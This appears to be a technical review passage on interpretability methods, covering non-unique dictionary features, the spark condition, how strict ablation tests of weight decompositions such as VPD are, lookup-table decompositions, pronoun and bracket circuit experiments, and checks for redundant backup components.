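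The problem is harder to fix when a dictionary gets a perfect score with the wrong features. If a dictionary has more latents than there are features, many settings can rebuild every feature exactly. In one demonstration with four features, the error was almost zero although none of the learned directions matched a true one. The proof uses an approximation that considers features one at a time, so inputs that combine features might rule out some of these solutions.

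Even with a fixed dictionary, an activation can have several equally good descriptions. Suppose a dictionary has latents for cat, (1, 0), for car, (0, 1), and for their mixture, (0.707, 0.707). The activation (2, 1) equals both 2 × cat + 1 × car and 1 × cat + 1.41 × mixture. Both descriptions are exact and use two latents, so they have the same error and sparsity, yet a person would read them differently. A penalty on total strength would favour the description with the mixture, and a penalty on description length would favour whichever uses more common strengths, but the choice would then depend on the added penalty.

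*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* gives a classical condition that rules out such ties. The spark of a dictionary is the size of the smallest set of its directions in which one is a weighted sum of the others. If the spark is greater than 2m, no activation has two exact descriptions with m or fewer latents. In the pentagon network, any three directions form such a set, so the spark is 3 and the condition guarantees a unique description only for one active feature. That is why the first and third features together looked the same as a weaker version of the second.

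Feature splitting weakens this guarantee. If a large dictionary keeps latents for "blue" and "square" and adds one for "blue square" that points along their sum, the dictionary's spark is at most 3, however many dimensions the layer has.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that, if training succeeds, a run on a large enough sample of the data will find the same features as a run on all of it. But they assume that all the best solutions contain the same features. Without that assumption, two runs could each reach a best solution and still find different features.

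### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss both sides of whether an explanation needs to be unique. The case for uniqueness is that people look for a single account that ties their observations together, and feel they have not understood when they have several incompatible accounts. If uniqueness matters for this reason, researchers need stricter criteria for explanations. One proposal is that an explanation should account for all of a network's internal states and give a causal reason for anything it leaves out.

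On the other hand, science often uses several descriptions of the same thing. Physicists can write classical mechanics in Lagrangian form, which uses positions and velocities, or in Hamiltonian form, which uses positions and momenta. Both forms give the same predictions, and nobody has to decide which one is true. Paulo and Belrose accordingly suggest treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activations. Barez and colleagues give similar advice and add that researchers should report how stable their latents are across seeds.

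The comparison with physics is convincing when people can translate one description into the other. This is roughly true when two dictionaries divide the same subspace along different axes. The comparison doesn't apply to the one-step and two-step accounts of the Boolean network, because an experiment can show that one of them is wrong.

Having several valid descriptions also matters more for some conclusions than for others. Bricken and colleagues could test their Arabic latent by removing it, whatever other runs might have found. But some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and so confirm, for example, that it will never lie. That requires a complete list, and a latent that appears in only one run out of nine is missing from the lists the other eight produce.

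## How severe should the removal test be?

Removing a single part and seeing what changes is fairly simple. Testing a whole decomposition is harder because it marks many parts as unimportant on each input. At a typical token, VPD marks all but about 205 of its roughly 10,000 live subcomponents as unimportant. Researchers can remove all of the unimportant subcomponents at once or only some of them, and a decomposition can pass one test and fail the other.

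"Local ablatability" is a general description of all these tests. Braun and colleagues name two versions, stochastic and adversarial ablatability.

### From one removal to every removal

Suppose a decomposition splits a network's weights θ into parts and marks a set S of them as important on the input x. If f(x | θ) is the network's output, there are three main versions of the test, from weakest to strongest:

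- **Joint removal.** The output stays about the same when only the parts in S remain.
- **Random removal.** The output stays about the same, on average, when each part outside S stays or goes at random.
- **Any removal.** For every set T that contains S, f(x | sum of the parts in T) ≈ f(x | θ).

The last version includes the first, because T can be S itself. It also covers far more cases than anyone could check. Twenty unimportant parts allow more than a million sets, and VPD has thousands of unimportant parts at each token.

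In January 2025, Braun and colleagues stated both the joint version of the test and the strictest version. They also required that a decomposition pass when unimportant parts are only partly removed. Their method, APD, only estimated whether a decomposition would pass. Bushnaq and colleagues used random removals, and VPD added a search for the most damaging ones.

A decomposition with no error on unlimited random removals would also pass the strictest test. In practice there is always some error, and random removals can miss rare combinations. For example, if the output changes only when 20 particular parts are all missing, removing each part with probability one half would reveal the problem about once in a million trials.

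Random removal can be less severe than joint removal, as it was for VPD, whose random masks leave about half of each unimportant subcomponent in place.

### What to put in a part's place

When researchers remove part of a network's activations, they also have to choose what replaces it. They can use zero, the part's average value, its value on another input chosen at random, or its value on a closely matched input. Any of these can do damage that has little to do with the lost information. For example, if a neuron's activation is always between 4 and 6, the next layer has never received a zero from it. A value taken from a text about other people might make the model name one of them.

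Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this "spoofing" the model. They propose replacing a component with whichever constant does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

M(x) is the model's normal output, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference. The constant a carries no information about the input, and on average it never does more damage than setting the component to zero, to its average or to a randomly chosen value. Values from matched inputs remove less information than a constant does, but they did more damage in experiments. Li and Janson, who ran the experiments, take this as evidence that most of that damage came from spoofing.

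Li and Janson measure how well the model could do without a component, so they give the model the best possible replacement for it. VPD does almost the opposite and looks for the most damaging removal, because it tests the claim that a part doesn't matter, and a single damaging removal is evidence against that claim.

Braun and colleagues say that decomposing weights avoids having to choose a replacement, because researchers can shrink a piece of the weights towards zero. But the problem doesn't disappear completely. One subcomponent in the last layer of their model seems to act mainly as a constant that sets the usual size of the activations. Removing it nearly destroyed a prediction, though this probably removed little information about the text.

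### Two large effects that cancel

Suppose a model gives a word a score of 2. One important part adds 2, and two other parts add 5 and −5. Removing those two together leaves the score at 2, so a decomposition can mark both as unimportant and still pass the joint test. Removing only the part that adds 5 lowers the score to −3, and removing only the part that adds −5 raises it to 7. To pass the strictest test, the decomposition must mark both as important or combine them into a single part that adds nothing.

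The better choice depends on whether the two effects come from the same mechanism. If they do, and always occur together, combining them loses nothing. If one mechanism makes the word more likely and another makes it less likely, the prediction depends on the balance between them, and an explanation that leaves out both would not show this.

VPD's test may be too strict in the first case. VPD removes subcomponents separately during training and groups them into larger components only afterwards, so it can remove just half of a mechanism. Braun and colleagues don't know whether this causes substantial problems, but suggest that grouping subcomponents during training might allow shorter descriptions.

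### A decomposition that is only a lookup table

Cancellation also allows a more extreme trick, which Braun and colleagues describe. The decomposition has one invented part for every input in the training data. Each part produces the right output on its own input and counts as unimportant on all the others. A final part, marked as unimportant on every input, makes the parts sum to the network's real weights.

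The cat and car layer from earlier, which computes 2a + 3b, shows how this works. The table gives an invented part for each of three pictures. Several of the weights are arbitrary because they multiply zero on the only picture where their part has to work.

| Part | Weights for a and b | Marked important on | Output there |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 7) | Cat only | 2 |
| Second | (−4, 3) | Car only | 3 |
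| Third | (5, 0) | Both | 5 |
| Filler | (−1, −7) | Nothing | None needed |

The four parts add up to (2, 3), the layer's true weights. Each picture needs only one part, which gives exactly the right output. By these measures, the table beats the sensible split into (2, 0) and (0, 3), which needs two parts for a picture with both a cat and a car. But you can't tell from the table's first part that the layer gives cars a weight of 3.

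You can build the table from the layer's outputs without knowing how the layer computes them. The table also has no part for a new input. Braun and colleagues described a version in 2025 that uses an invented expert network for each task instead of a part for each input, so the same trick can produce parts that look like broad skills.

The table fails if we keep a supposedly unimportant part along with the chosen one. On the cat picture, keeping the first two parts changes the output from 2 to −2, and keeping the first part and the filler changes it to 1. Keeping all four parts restores the correct output, so a test that compared only the full set with the chosen part would miss the problem.

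The table works only because something else has already chosen the right part for each picture. *making sense of parameter space decomposition* (2025) explains that the network that predicts importance could do much of the calculation by making that choice. Random removals make this harder because they often leave unwanted parts in place alongside the chosen one.

### Combining explanations of single inputs

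Passing the strictest test also lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose S₁ is the set of important parts on one input, x₁, and S₂ is the set on another, x₂. Combining them gives a set that contains both, so the test requires

f(x₁ | parts in S₁ or S₂) ≈ f(x₁ | θ)

f(x₂ | parts in S₁ or S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | θ)

The sensible and invented splits of the cat and car layer both work one picture at a time. The sensible parts for a cat picture and a car picture combine into (2, 3), which gives the right outputs of 2 and 3, but the invented parts for the same pictures combine into (−2, 10), which gives the wrong outputs of −2 and 10.

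Braun and colleagues hope to build up from explaining single inputs to explaining behaviours such as closing brackets, and eventually the whole model. Passing the joint test on every input separately would not be enough for this. They don't yet know how much robustness that goal would need, or whether their decomposition has it.

### Six parts or 150 for one pronoun

They compared weak and strong removals on the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", their small language model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They kept the subcomponents fixed and searched for the smallest set that still predicted "her".

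When the search tested only the case where everything else was removed, it found six subcomponents, which form two easy-to-follow routes. One carries information about femaleness from "princess" to the next word, and the other responds to "lost" by making an object pronoun more likely.

The researchers then repeated the search against an adversary that chose removals to damage the prediction. This time the search kept 150 subcomponents. The table shows the probability of "her" for both circuits.

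| Circuit | Only the circuit kept | Random removal | Adversarial removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

A search with random removals found a circuit of 14 subcomponents, which also fell below 0.0005 under adversarial removal. A random test can therefore be nearly as easy to satisfy as a joint test when an optimiser searches for the circuit.

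The six subcomponents do describe something real, since they closely match the most influential routes in the larger circuit and predict "her" after "The lady lost". But they leave out the parts that stop the model from choosing other words. Even the larger circuit seems to miss something, since the adversary can push the probability below the original 0.586.

Circuits found without an adversary often predict the right word more confidently than the model does, which Braun and colleagues see as another sign of unfaithfulness. This is weak evidence, because the 150-part circuit gives "her" a probability of 1.000 when run alone. Both searches rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than one close to the model's 0.586, so overconfidence was likely with or without an adversary.

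In a similar sentence about a prince, the model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. The adversarial search kept 160 subcomponents for this sentence, 95 of which also appear at the same positions in the princess circuit. The joint test again kept just six. When the researchers ran those six on the princess sentence, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model uses male pronouns unless something indicates otherwise, which would have been hard to learn from the princess circuit alone.

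An experiment on closing brackets gives better evidence that the joint test overlooks parts the model uses. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. The adversarial search found 158 subcomponents, including five that write the output of the second layer's attention at "v". The researchers removed the second-layer attention outputs at that position in three settings:

| Setting | Probability of ">" after removal |
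|---|---|
| Full model | 0.015 |
| Circuit alone | About 1.000 |
| Circuit with adversarial removal of other parts | 0.021 |

These outputs seem dispensable if we look only at the circuit, but the full model almost never predicts ">" without them. We can see this without an adversary. The same problem could affect many published circuits, because researchers usually find them by removing everything outside the circuit at once. Drori found misleading circuits in weight-sparse models that way.

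### When the strictest test is too strict

An adversary can also make a good decomposition fail the test by combining many trivial effects. Suppose 10,000 unimportant parts each change a score, half by +0.001 and half by −0.001, so that their effects cancel when all are present. If we randomly keep each part with probability one half, the score typically shifts by about 0.05. An adversary can keep all the positive parts and remove all the negative ones, which shifts the score by 5,000 × 0.001 = 5.

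The table compares these parts with the pair that added 5 and −5.

| Removal | Shift from the pair | Shift from 10,000 tiny parts |
|---|---|---|
| All together | 0 | 0 |
| Each kept with probability one half | About 3.5 typically | About 0.05 typically |
| Worst choice | 5 | 5 |

Neither the joint test nor an unrestricted adversary can distinguish the two cases. Random removal distinguishes them here, but only because the pair's effect is easy to find by chance.

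Small effects like these could be common if networks use superposition. A network may hold more circuits than it has neurons, with each unused circuit adding a little interference to the others. In normal use, this interference mostly cancels out. An explanation that listed every source of interference would be accurate but hardly shorter than the network.

Braun and colleagues therefore require the adversary to use the same removals on a whole batch of texts when they evaluate a decomposition, which makes it harder to exploit the noise in any one text. If the signs of the 10,000 small effects varied independently across 100 texts, the adversary could raise the average score by only about 0.4 instead of 5. If a pair added 5 and −5 on every text, the adversary could still shift the average by 5.

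During training, the adversary keeps its choices from one batch to the next and improves them a little each time. This takes less compute than starting again for each batch, but training with VPD might leave the adversary stuck in a weak strategy, so the evaluation uses a new adversary for each batch.

The restriction also affects how to interpret the pronoun circuits, because that search concerned a single sentence and its adversary could tune its removals to that sentence's noise. Braun and colleagues argue that all 150 subcomponents probably play some role, since the search would otherwise have dropped them, but some may only prevent the adversary from exploiting interference. The number that matter in ordinary use could therefore be well below 150, though the bracket experiment suggests it is higher than the joint test's count.

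### How much removal VPD withstands

Even with this restriction, VPD is far from passing the strictest test. The researchers measured how much the model's predictions changed on 128 passages when the adversary had more steps to improve its removals.

| Adversarial steps | Divergence from the original predictions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 means the altered model gives about 2.3 times less probability, on average, to the tokens the original expected. Guessing equally among all 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of about 8. After 160 steps, then, removing only parts marked as unimportant can make the model much worse than uniform guessing.

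Some of this damage may still come from interference, since the adversary can adjust a huge number of masks to fit 128 passages. But Braun and colleagues suspect that a better decomposition could be substantially more robust. They also call their adversary relatively primitive, and a stronger one would probably find damaging removals in fewer steps, so the number of steps is not a fixed measure of severity.

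One practical answer is that a decomposition should withstand the removals people realistically want to make, on the texts they care about. Someone erasing a model's knowledge of biology, for example, would remove subcomponents that matter in texts about biology. Those subcomponents are unlikely to match the noise in a text about football. If they did, the damage would probably be limited to a few such texts, but a systematic defect could affect many texts about other subjects.

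This is reasonable when people choose what to remove based on its meaning, but less reassuring when a program chooses based on the effects of removal, as in automated circuit searches. The safe level of robustness therefore depends on both how someone will search and what they want to remove.

Braun and colleagues also concede that the parts responsible for interference are slightly involved in the output. Leaving these parts out makes an explanation much shorter but only mostly faithful. They suggest replacing the nearly yes-or-no importance values with a scale, so that people could choose between a short account of the main parts and a longer, more accurate one.

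An experiment on a larger model gives the practical standard some support. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes only the weights that matter for chosen texts and leaves everything else in a catch-all part. An adversary can remove any amount of the catch-all part on the chosen texts, but the catch-all part stays in place on other texts.

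They used this method on a 12-layer model that had learned to complete two common lines of Python code, "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Removing the subcomponents specific to one completion erased that completion and barely affected other text. When they trained a decomposition on the two lines alone, it reproduced both completions, but removing its subcomponents badly damaged the model's performance on other text. Being able to remove parts safely on a few inputs therefore does little to guarantee that they can be removed safely on others.

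They also swapped the directions that two pairs of subcomponents write to, and the model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". The method had not been trained to allow such swaps, so this is a harder test than removal. But short memorised phrases are easy to edit, as Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge, and broader knowledge may be harder.

### Backups that the test can miss

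A decomposition can pass even the strictest removal test and still leave out something the model uses. Suppose two parts, A and B, each supply enough evidence for an answer, and the output can't exceed 1:

output = min(1, A + B), with A = 1 and B = 1

If a decomposition marks only A as important, removing any amount of B leaves the output at 1. The decomposition therefore passes the strictest test, and it scores better for leaving B out because the method favors having few important parts. Marking only B would score equally well, so another run might mark B instead.

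This matters to anyone who wants to remove a fact from a model. An engineer who deleted A would find that the model still gave the answer, because B is enough to produce it. A stronger adversary doesn't help, because it can remove only the parts marked as unimportant, and removing B doesn't change the output as long as A stays.

Vigouroux and Sharkey propose removing a subcomponent separately from the full model and from the circuit of supposedly important parts, then comparing the damage. In the example, removing A from the full model changes nothing, but removing it from a circuit that contains only A lowers the output from 1 to 0. The difference shows that something outside the circuit was acting as a backup.

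The comparison is reliable only if the backup makes up for nearly all of the loss and the circuit performs clearly worse without the subcomponent. The researchers therefore flag a subcomponent only if removing it raises the divergence by less than 0.1 in the full model and by more than 0.2 in the circuit.

They first tried this on a toy transformer that copies a number from 1 to 15. During training, they randomly switched off one of its two attention layers, so each layer had to learn to copy the number by itself. A later step had no such backup. The check flagged many of the attention subcomponents, so the decomposition had missed redundant parts.

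In language models, the check found no sign of missing backups for the "np" and "pd" completions. But it flagged some subcomponents in a decomposition of how a four-layer model processes CSS, a language for styling web pages. Vigouroux and Sharkey call this preliminary evidence that the decomposition is incomplete.

The clean result for "np" and "pd" is weaker evidence than it seems, because few subcomponents meet both conditions. For "np", removing a subcomponent often did more damage in the full model than in the circuit, which makes the comparison unreliable. The check would also miss a backup that made up for only half of the loss. Vigouroux and Sharkey say that methods for decomposing whole networks, such as VPD, have not addressed redundancy either.
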